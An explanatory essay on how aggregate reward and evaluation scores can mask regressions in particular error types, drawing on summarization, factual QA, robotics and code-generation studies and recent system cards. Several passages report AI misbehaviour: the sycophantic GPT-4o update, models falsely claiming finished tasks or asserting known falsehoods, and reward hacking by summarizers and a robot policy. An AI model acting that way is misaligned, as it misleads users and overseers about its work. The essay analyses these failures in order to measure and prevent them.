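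Limits can also conflict. It may be impossible to include 95% of the important facts in a summary of under 50 words. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) allows for several limits at once, each with its own minimum, but no training method can meet incompatible limits. In the basic method the multipliers would then keep rising, which developers can treat as a warning and respond to by relaxing one limit or deciding which takes priority. Moskovitz and colleagues kept their multipliers within fixed bounds to make training stable, and with bounds like those the model may simply miss a limit.

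### Who chooses the limit

In these projects, the researchers chose the limits, usually considering how well training worked. Baichuan's team set its thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 after studying the distribution of task rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues looked for the levels that gave the best evaluation score, and Chambon and colleagues tried several speed cutoffs and kept the ones that worked. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the limit in Safe RLHF as a predefined safety threshold, which leaves open who should define it.

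These are sensible ways to choose a training setting, but they don't determine how many wrong doses a hospital should accept. Clinicians and the people responsible for patient safety should decide that, and the engineers should tell them how much average quality each limit would sacrifice. The engineers can estimate this from the multiplier, λ. If λ settles at 5, allowing one more percentage point of wrong doses would raise average quality by roughly 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The people setting the limit can then decide whether that gain justifies more wrong doses.

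## The case for reporting every error category

Better weights, rebalancing and limits all change how a model learns. Supporters of reporting by category want developers to show which errors became more common whenever they publish results, whatever training method they used. A hospital usually can't retrain a summarizer, but with this information it can refuse a new version that invents more facts than the old one.

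### Breakdowns and item-level results

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard document to accompany each trained model. According to the summary in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), a card has nine sections, which cover topics such as the test data and ethical risks. One section breaks down performance by each relevant factor and by combinations of factors.

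Combinations of categories can matter a great deal. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong about women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and about men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. Separate breakdowns by sex and by skin type would have shown smaller gaps.

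Model cards came before general-purpose language models, and *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the model card template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. The template also breaks down results more by type of input than by type of error. A report on a summarizer needs both breakdowns, since unsupported claims might be rare in summaries of news articles but common in those of medical notes.

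Burnell and colleagues ask for more than a card. They have four recommendations:

- Break results down by any feature that researchers expect or know to affect performance, and explain how the scores were combined.
- Build benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and label every test item.
- Publish each system's result on each item.
- Publish the items' labels, so that other people can do their own analyses.

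One of their examples is an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists. It also missed several cancers that all six had found, and the researchers couldn't easily explain why. A hospital that saw only the overall comparison might replace its radiologists with the system, but the case-by-case results are a reason to use both.

Few researchers published such results at the time. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* repeats the demand and presents OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes linking each published score to the details of the test run behind it. Because this standard is permissive, developers can presumably still omit a category.

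### Repairs and new errors

A negative flip is a test item that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 items rises from 80% to 85%. Very different changes could produce that result:

| Errors repaired | New errors | Share of previously correct items now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 50 | 6% |
| 200 | 150 | 19% |

In the last row, the extreme case, the new model fixes every old error and all of its 150 errors are new. People who use a model every day learn which tasks it handles well and stop checking those. Negative flips occur on those tasks, so they can do more harm than the same number of old errors.

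Some flips between right and wrong answers happen by chance, because language models pick their words partly at random. If a model has a 90% chance of getting an item right, it will go from right to wrong in 9% of repeated pairs of runs (0.9 × 0.1), even though the model hasn't changed. Developers should therefore run the old model twice, count the flips between those runs, and see how far the flips from the old model to the new one exceed that baseline.

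Evaluators who count flips still need to count errors by category and rate their severity, which a count alone can't show. But the rate and severity can both stay the same while the errors move to different cases. Suppose a summarizer gives wrong doses in 20 of 1,000 summaries both before and after an update, and the errors are equally serious, but they move from adults' notes to children's. An item-level comparison would reveal that change, which would matter to a children's ward.

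### Wrong answers and missing answers

A model can get a factual question right, get it wrong or decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives all three rates for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row of this table can be calculated from the others.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
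| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Correct, of the questions it answered | 24% | 46% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks o4-mini above the newer model, although o4-mini gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model would rank higher if the penalty for each wrong answer were more than about one twenty-fifth of the credit for a correct one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this pattern to the scoring of most benchmarks, which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess might earn a point and an admission of ignorance can't, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Developers who optimize for such benchmarks end up rewarding guesses.

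Kalai and colleagues don't think extra reporting will solve this. They argue that a few hallucination tests have little effect when so many established benchmarks reward guessing, so those benchmarks must change their scoring. This is the argument for better weights, applied to evaluation. It is a good objection to putting one hallucination test at the back of a long document, but a weaker objection to reporting three rates for every benchmark whose graders already distinguish wrong answers from missing ones.

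Reports still need all three rates even with better scoring. If a wrong answer cancels a correct one, a model with 60% correct and 20% wrong gets the same net score as a model with 40% correct and none wrong. Someone looking up drug interactions would have good reason to prefer the second model.

### How system cards from 2026 report errors

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) already uses that net score. It has 6,000 questions and an index from −100 to 100 that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score in the original paper, at 4.8. By late 2026, the top model on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scored 54, even though the testing company, Artificial Analysis, had removed questions that had become too easy.

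Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses the public part of this benchmark. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower than that of its predecessor, Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The net score alone would have hidden the increase in incorrect answers, which Anthropic describes in the card's opening summary.

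An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, is a clearer example of an overall score rising while one type of error worsened. The Decoder reported that it gained 7 points on the index over Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic noted a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, including abstentions, so the 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers were false. The rate can rise even as wrong answers become rarer. If a model goes from 40 correct, 24 wrong and 36 unanswered to 60 correct, 20 wrong and 20 unanswered, its hallucination rate rises from 40% to 50%. This probably didn't happen with Opus 5. Unless Opus 4.8 already got about three-quarters of the questions right,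 the two published changes imply that wrong answers also rose as a share of all questions. A category report therefore needs the raw counts, or at least the denominator.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often the new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. But the card's hallucinations section gives no abstention rate, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from knowing more and how much from answering less. The test also consists of earlier models' failures, which makes it good for finding repairs but poor for finding negative flips.

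Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does break a total into categories. It tested whether Astra caused unwanted outcomes while using workplace software, with and without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy lowered the overall rate from 3.4% to 3.0%. Unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while leaks of private data rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruptions from zero to 0.3%. Those increases may well be noise, but the table has no margins of error.

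### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back the update on April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The cause appears to have been a change to a composite reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers.

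Before the release, the company had this evidence:

- Its offline tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but their hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.
- None of its release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk.

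OpenAI went ahead because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. If people like flattery, a test of what they like will favor the flattering model, and adding users will make the result more precise without correcting that bias.

The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating behavior problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is an indirect measure or testers' impressions. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some users try certain models early, and to publish known limitations even for small updates.

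This case is awkward for supporters of category reporting, because even a complete table of OpenAI's test results would have looked fine. Sycophancy wouldn't have been in it. Yet Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's guidelines for model behavior already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. Developers should therefore base the list of categories on the behavior they have said they want, not on the tests they have. An entry reading "sycophancy: not measured" would have given testers a place to record their unease.

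Anthropic now measures sycophancy, and its September card reports that Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models, invented the contents of files and messages less often, and made fewer false claims to have finished a task. But it was also more willing to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to, if it considered the harm low. A single honesty score would have combined all of these results.

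### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Developers can also miss an error category when they test the reward itself. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a model that scores a robot's performance from camera images. In one task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one, an error the researchers call a wrong-object failure.

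A common check on such a reward is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5. Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.813 in one of the experiments. Against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.372, so opening the wrong drawer usually scored higher than opening the right one. *TOPReward* (2026) reports a higher overall AUROC for Robometer, 0.930, on a separate benchmark of 279 robot attempts.

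The overall figure is a weighted average:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Most failures were attempts that made little progress, and Robometer easily recognized them. If λ is 0.2, for example, an AUROC of 0.372 against wrong-object failures and 0.923 against the others gives an overall AUROC of 0.2 × 0.372 + 0.8 × 0.923 = 0.813. Even if every wrong-object failure outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still be 0.74.

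The researchers then trained the robot's control model. The table shows results from a different starting model, for which Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall and 0.539 against wrong-object failures. As a control, they also trained the model on the simulator's record of whether the drawer had opened.

| Outcome | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on the simulator's record |
|---|---|---|---|
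| Success | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 47.6% | 53.2% |

With Robometer as the reward, success rose by 10 points and total failures fell, but wrong-drawer failures rose by almost 11 points. Those failures scored 0.61 on average, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but well above the 0.32 average for all attempts. Training favors whatever scores above the average, as in the covariance law. When Luo and colleagues tested the trained models on a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures had risen from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials, and successes from 10.8% to 17.5%.

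They also compared individual attempts before and after training, using the starting model from the 0.813 experiment. Across five training runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes, while 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Those 189 attempts had also failed before training, so they aren't negative flips, and a comparison that records only right and wrong would show no change in them. But a robot that opens the wrong drawer can do more damage than one that makes no progress, so item-level results should include the type of error.

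Before any training, developers can run the current model, sort its attempts by outcome and score them all with the proposed reward. If a type of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace, training is likely to make it more common. This check correctly predicted the result in all nine of the main training studies, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions in advance. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Developers of a summarizer could similarly check whether summaries with unsupported claims score above the average for the same document.

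### A report for the summarizer

Suppose a hospital wants to use the summarizer from the original example, whose total score rose from 0.74 to 0.80. The developers test both versions on the same 500 documents. Before testing, they and the hospital define a severe error as one that could change a patient's treatment, and they agree on the largest decline they will accept in each category. The rates, scores and weights below come from the original example, and the other figures are made up.

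| Category | Before | After | Change (95% interval) | Severe errors | Weight | Largest decline agreed in advance | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 10% | 20% | +8.5 to +11.5 points | 5 → 14 | 0.4 | +1 point, no rise in severe errors | No |
| Omitted facts | 40% | 20% | −22 to −18 points | 30 → 12 | 0.4 | +2 points, no rise in severe errors | Yes |
| Brevity score | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.08 to +0.12 | None | 0.2 | −0.05 | Yes |
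| Misleading emphasis | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | Unknown | 0 | None set | Unknown |
| Total score | 0.74 | 0.80 | +0.05 to +0.07 | 35 → 26 | | | |

A note below the table should give the item-level changes. For example, the new version might have fixed three of the five severe unsupported claims and introduced 12 others, for a total of 14.

The update fails because unsupported claims rose by ten times the agreed amount. Its defenders could fairly reply that severe errors fell overall, from 35 to 26, because the new version omits far fewer important facts. The hospital might agree and accept the update, but the people who set the limit would then be overriding it openly, having seen both numbers, instead of approving a 0.06 rise in the total score.

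The agreement should also cover a change whose interval extends partly beyond the limit. For severe errors, a cautious rule is to reject the update unless the whole interval is within the limit. If the change is in brevity, the hospital could reasonably accept the update.

### Choosing the result you like

Critics reasonably object that a long table lets everyone find a result they like. On Artificial Analysis' late-2026 list, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score and its Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy (68%). Both companies can therefore truthfully advertise a first place on the same test.

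A single score doesn't remove this freedom, because somebody still chooses the measure and the weights. One such choice is to rank by accuracy, which puts o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, and a reader who sees only the accuracy figures can't tell that the choice matters. A better protection is to fix the categories, weights and limits before anyone sees the results. Burnell and colleagues also recommend specifying the important features in advance where possible. The total can stay in the table for people who need a ranking.

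Developers decide which rows to publish, so they can be more selective than readers can. They sometimes have good reasons to remove a row. OpenAI dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions from the Astra card because recent models had scored close to the maximum on them. But a developer could also drop a test because the new model did badly on it. To rule that out, developers can keep the same rows from one release to the next, explain each removal, and run the old model on any test they add.

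Reporting every category also makes a report long. Anthropic's September card runs to more than 200 pages, which few customers will read, so it helps that the summary names the main regressions. Anthropic did the same in June for Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests more reliably than its predecessor but also turned down more legitimate ones. A report could sensibly begin with a short table of the categories that can block a release and put the rest in a long appendix. With enough categories, a few will get worse by chance, so a surprising decline in the appendix should be retested before anyone acts on it.

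## Evidence from summaries and long answers

Better weights, rebalancing, limits and category reports all have downsides for developers. Whether they are worthwhile depends first on how often a better total score comes with a worse score in some category, and on how large that loss is. In summaries and long answers, the usual trade-off is between detail and accuracy. Models often lose detail when the reward counts only accuracy, and a reward that counts both doesn't always prevent a severe loss.

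### Early experiments

Developers of summarizers long relied on ROUGE, a family of scores that measure how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, compared three ways of training a model to summarize news articles. One model learned to predict the reference summary word by word, another used reinforcement learning to raise ROUGE-L, and the third did both. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

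| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best overlap score wrote the least readable summaries, which often ended in short, truncated sentences. One ended in stray words and periods but still scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 42 and 44 for the other models' summaries of the same article. The reward had no term for readability, but adding word prediction to the training in effect supplied one. The combined training produced the best ratings, though its ROUGE-1 score was about 1.3 points lower. This is good evidence that a better-chosen single objective can be enough.

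In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) used human judgment instead of ROUGE. They trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then trained language models to raise its score. Labelers also rated the summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The new models beat models that had only learned to imitate human-written reference summaries on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Part of the improvement came from writing longer summaries. After adjusting for length, people still preferred the largest model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, down from roughly 70%.

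So training on a single learned score can improve every measured quality at once, but only up to a point. In a test with an earlier reward model, the researchers varied how far training could move the language model from its starting point. Small changes improved the summaries, but as the changes grew, people liked the summaries less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Labelers compared whole summaries, so the result doesn't show which errors became more common.

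A preference between whole summaries also does not show how people weigh one error against another. In a deliberately hard example, a woman posted about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary wrongly described her as having doubts about trying on dresses, while the other was accurate but missed the gist of her post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

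### The XSum collapse

The most extreme case comes from Lu and Jiang, who trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Their reward gave equal weight to three scores:

- coverage: ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference's words that the summary contains in the same order
- faithfulness: ROUGE-L precision, the share of the summary's words that match the reference in this way
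- conciseness: whether the summary is shorter than the average so far in training

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.241 | 0.054 |
| Faithfulness | 0.155 | 0.794 |
| Conciseness | 1.000 | 0.944 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.465 | 0.597 |
| Length (tokens) | 44 | about 4 |

The total rose by 28% while coverage fell by 78%.

Faithfulness measures only whether the source supports what a summary says, so a summary that makes a single supported claim is 100% faithful no matter how many important facts it leaves out.

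In this experiment, the final summaries hardly made any claims. Their scores imply that they were roughly 7% as long as the references (0.054 / 0.794), or one or two words for a 20-word reference. Those words count as faithful here if the reference contains them, so the rise in faithfulness is little evidence that the summaries were true. The loss of coverage was real, since a reader can't learn what happened in a news story from one or two words.

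Whether the total rose or fell depended on its formula. An F1 score calculated from the same averages would have fallen from 0.19 to 0.10, because F1 is low whenever either part is low. The product of coverage and faithfulness would have risen slightly, from 0.037 to 0.043. The collapse would have lowered a weighted sum only if coverage had more than about 61% of the weight, with the rest split equally.

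The rebalancing method, COVER, eventually gave coverage 68% of the weight. Under those weights, the original model would have scored higher than the collapsed one (0.35 against 0.30), yet coverage didn't recover. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model still produces, and by then the model almost never wrote a full sentence.

This was a single run of a small model, and the target for conciseness kept shrinking along with the summaries. The run shows how large the loss can be, but it is weak evidence of how often such losses happen.

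### When a lower score is an improvement

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, also trained summarizers on XSum, but they based the reward on an entailment classifier instead of the reference summaries. This kind of model estimates whether one text follows from another, and the reward was higher if it rated the summary as following from the article. A second term penalized the summarizer for moving away from its original behavior.

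The table shows results for a model with 11 billion parameters. For the human ratings, three people judged each of 100 summaries from each source and answered "no" if they saw even a slight flaw.

| | Before training | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 41.8 | 44.8 | – |
| Length (tokens) | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 | – |
| Supported, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% | – |
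| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% | 23.6% |
| Salient, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% | 62.6% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% | 30.3% |

People preferred the version with the lowest ROUGE score on all three qualities in the table, although a developer who watched only ROUGE and length would have concluded that training was making the summaries worse. The mismatch is mostly due to the references. XSum uses the opening sentence of each article as the reference and the rest as the source. The opening often contains facts that the rest doesn't repeat, so a summary can improve by becoming less like its reference.

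Another dataset has the same problem as XSum. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 news articles for which labelers strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary. Thirteen of those reference summaries omitted a key point, and ten added information that wasn't in the article.

Some of the omissions in the entailment experiment were real losses, though. Roit and colleagues inspected 60 changes that reversed the classifier's label for a summary, and 27 of them dropped a detail. One summary originally included the arrest of two people on suspicion of manslaughter, and the later version left out the suspected crime. A yes-or-no question about salience can miss this kind of loss, because a one-sentence summary can keep the main point without the detail.

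The classifier was also too lenient, accepting 95% of the best model's summaries while people accepted 57%. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as names, numbers and job titles that the article didn't mention. With a model of only 220 million parameters, the same method produced summaries half as long as the references, which is the kind of reward hacking seen in the collapse.

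The two XSum experiments had opposite results, and they don't isolate the cause. Roit and colleagues used a larger model, compared summaries with the article instead of the reference, and had no reward for brevity. Any of these differences might have prevented a collapse.

### Detail and accuracy in long answers

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models to make fewer false claims. For long answers, a judge model split each response into claims and checked them. A response scored 1 if every claim passed and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for formatting faults and up to 0.2 for thin content.

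Like other strict gates on claims, this one favors short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, a response with four claims has an expected reward of 0.61 even after the full 0.2 penalty for thin content, compared with 0.36 for a response with twenty claims.

The models became much briefer. On Facts Grounding, which tests answers based on a supplied document, the share of MiMo-7B's responses with no unsupported claims rose from 35.0% to 79.4%, while the average number of claims fell from 14.2 to 5.4. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were correct gives the number of correct claims in an average response, and the remainder are wrong. FactScore and LongFact supply no document, so the model must answer from memory.

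| Test | Model | Correct claims, before → after | Wrong claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts Grounding | MiMo-7B | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| Facts Grounding | Qwen3-4B | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| LongFact | MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| LongFact | Qwen3-4B | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FactScore | MiMo-7B | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| FactScore | Qwen3-4B | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

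Wrong claims fell in all six comparisons, by 48% to 85%. Correct claims fell in five of the six, by 18% to 58%. On Facts Grounding and LongFact, the models lost two to four correct claims for each wrong one they removed. That may help a reader who can't check the answer, but it may hurt one who asked in order to get the missing claims. In the last row, Qwen3-4B gave more correct claims and far fewer wrong ones on FactScore, so reducing wrong claims doesn't always mean losing correct ones.

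The share of fully correct responses makes the trained models look better than they are, because a response with no claims, such as a refusal, counts as correct. Qwen3-4B learned to refuse about 30% of the FactScore questions, and 44% of its responses were scored as fully correct, so refusals probably account for most of that score.

Short answers became more cautious too. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but its correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. On TriviaQA, an easier set of questions, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and correct ones rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

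Besides the penalty for thin content, the researchers tried two ways to keep long answers detailed:

- They gave a point when a judge model found the response more informative than the original model's, whatever its accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge kept choosing the short responses because the original model's long ones contained so many false claims.
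- They rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's response. This did produce more claims, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared on all three tests.

Wang and colleagues concluded that neither solved the problem and that developers must choose according to the application.

### Rewards that count what is missing

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had more success by adding a term for each shortcut they found. When they rewarded only the share of claims that were true, answers became shorter and less detailed. Rewarding detail as well left room for irrelevant facts. In one early experiment, a model that was asked about a lawyer named Leon Wildes gave his profession and then a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The final reward was

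reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims, F is the number that the evidence supports, and λ and μ are weights. Because of the added 1, a single supported claim scores only 0.5 on the first term, while 19 supported claims out of 20 score 0.90. The logarithm rewards detail with diminishing returns, so going from 1 supported claim to 3 adds as much to the score as going from 19 to 39. The last term discourages irrelevant answers.

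On average across six tests, the rate of false or unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points and answers contained 23% more factual statements. The judge model also preferred the new answers to the original model's more than half the time. These results are the best evidence here that a plain weighted sum can improve accuracy and detail together. However, the final tests used the original version of the claim checker that had supplied the reward, so they would miss errors the checker can't detect.

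In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) made missing facts a separate term in the reward. They sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the important true ones as a checklist. If a checklist has ten facts and an answer gets four right, contradicts one and omits five, its recall is 0.4 and its precision is 0.8. Another model scored how likely each claim in the answer was to be true, including claims not on the checklist.

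Rewards based on precision alone consistently lowered recall in the experiments, while the combined reward gave the best balance of precision and recall, as measured by F1. The checklist covers only facts that the original model could already state, so it protects existing knowledge but doesn't reward new facts.

Recent summarizers use similar combinations. *ReFeed* (2025), a method for revising summaries, treats faithfulness, completeness and conciseness as three separate targets. *SUMONE* (2026), which condenses the history of an AI agent's work, adds precision to recall and subtracts a penalty for length, because recall and precision alone could favor summaries that keep nearly everything. The penalty is proportional to length, so cutting a fact raises the score only if the reduction in the penalty outweighs the lost content. In the XSum experiment, by contrast, a summary received a reward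 for conciseness only if it was shorter than the average of all training summaries so far.

*MaxIM* (2026), which trains a model to update a summary as new text arrives, tests the effect of removing some of the reward's terms. In summaries of chatbot conversations, the contradiction rate was 4.27% with the full reward and 6.48% without the consistency term. Satisfaction rose by 0.05 with the full reward but fell by 0.18 without that term. In conversations of at least ten turns, however, satisfaction rose by 0.16 even without it. A developer who tested only long conversations could have dropped the consistency term and missed the extra contradictions.

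### What would settle the question

These studies can't establish how often a rising overall reward score hides a worsening error type, because researchers choose their own rewards and seldom publish failed runs. A useful estimate would need many runs across different models and random seeds, with every result published. Even if none of 20 runs showed a regression, the true rate could be as high as 14%. The models should include large ones, since the smallest summarizer in the entailment experiment failed in a way the larger ones didn't.

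Coverage also needs a better measure. A summary's overlap with a reference summary falls when it leaves out the reference's mistakes, and a count of claims gives trivia the same weight as essential facts. People could instead read each source and list its important facts before seeing any summaries. They should also check the final summaries by hand, because a model trained against an automatic checker may have learned to exploit the checker's errors.

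Finally, researchers should ask the original model for summaries as short as the trained model's. If these summaries are just as accurate, training has only made the model briefer, which a developer could have achieved with an instruction. If the trained model is more accurate at the same length and includes as many of the listed facts, it has improved, even if its ROUGE score fell.

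## Evidence from code generation

For code, the usual overall score is the share of programs that pass their tests, which can hide poor security, speed or maintainability (how easily other programmers can read and change a program). People often confuse three findings: that a quality such as security is poor, that it fails to improve while the pass rate rises, and that it gets worse. Only the last is a category regression, and showing one requires measuring the quality before and after the change.

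### Poor, stalled or worse

The largest collection of evidence is *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), which reviews 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of AI-written code and then retests some of the methods.

Models often write code that works but is insecure. On BaxBench, a benchmark of web back ends, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. On SusVibes, which gives coding agents tasks from real repositories, 57% of one agent's solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure. Neither result shows that security has declined, because earlier versions of the same models may have been worse.

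Speed is one quality that fails to improve. In Kadam's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 70% of problems from recent programming contests, and gpt-oss-120b solved 22%. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78 for efficiency and gpt-oss-120b scored 79, based on how many processor instructions their programs used.

Harm can increase even when the error rate stays the same. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 programs work and half of those are insecure. If an update raises the number that work to 80 and half of those are still insecure, the number of insecure programs that someone might use rises from 30 to 40.

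Most studies didn't collect the data needed to distinguish these cases. Apart from correctness, only 70 of the 628 measured any quality other than the one they targeted. In the other 558, a method that made code safer but slower would have looked like a success. Correctness got worse for 7.5% of the methods and went unreported for 28.5%, so the share that broke working code could be much higher. These percentages are approximate, since a language model extracted them and a second human coder disagreed with it about the direction of an effect in roughly one case in five.

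### Ten techniques with equal compute

Many methods for improving code call the model several times, so they may look good because they get more attempts. Kadam therefore gave ten techniques the same number of calls on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. Three of the techniques involve extra training, which was possible only for the Gemma models. The main comparison allowed four calls per task.

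The reference method, best-of-four, has the model write four programs. It discards any that fail the example tests in the prompt and keeps the one with the fewest warnings from static analyzers, weighted by seriousness. The analyzer loop uses its calls differently:

1. The model writes one program.
2. Static analyzers report up to three problems, security problems first.
3. The model revises the program, and the revision replaces the old version only if it passes the example tests and has fewer warnings.
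4. The loop repeats until the calls run out.

The table shows the number of maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines and a judge model's rating of readability and maintainability from 1 to 5.

| Model | Warnings, one answer | Warnings, best-of-four | Warnings, analyzer loop | Rating, one answer | Rating, best-of-four | Rating, analyzer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
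| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The analyzer loop left about half as many warnings as best-of-four, yet the judge rated its code lower on every model. This is a good reason to distrust warning counts when a method is meant to reduce them, but it is weaker evidence of a regression, because the loop's code still beat a single answer on three of the four models. Human raters found no clear difference between any technique and best-of-four, but they rated only about 10 to 14 programs for each technique and model, too few to detect a small difference.

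The loop improved security, but the drop in warnings overstates the gain. The share of Opus 5.5's programs with a security warning fell from 43% to 14%. On CWEval, a different set of tasks with expert-written security tests, the share of its programs that both worked and were secure rose from 75% to 80%.

With one call per task, an instruction to write high-quality code added 4 to 7 maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines for all four models, while the judge's ratings barely changed.

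Kadam also tested 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. Compared with a single answer, 51 improved the quality they targeted. Only one clearly beat best-of-n sampling, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did worse than best-of-n. Much of the improvement in code that this literature reports may therefore come from extra attempts.

### The losses on HumanEval+

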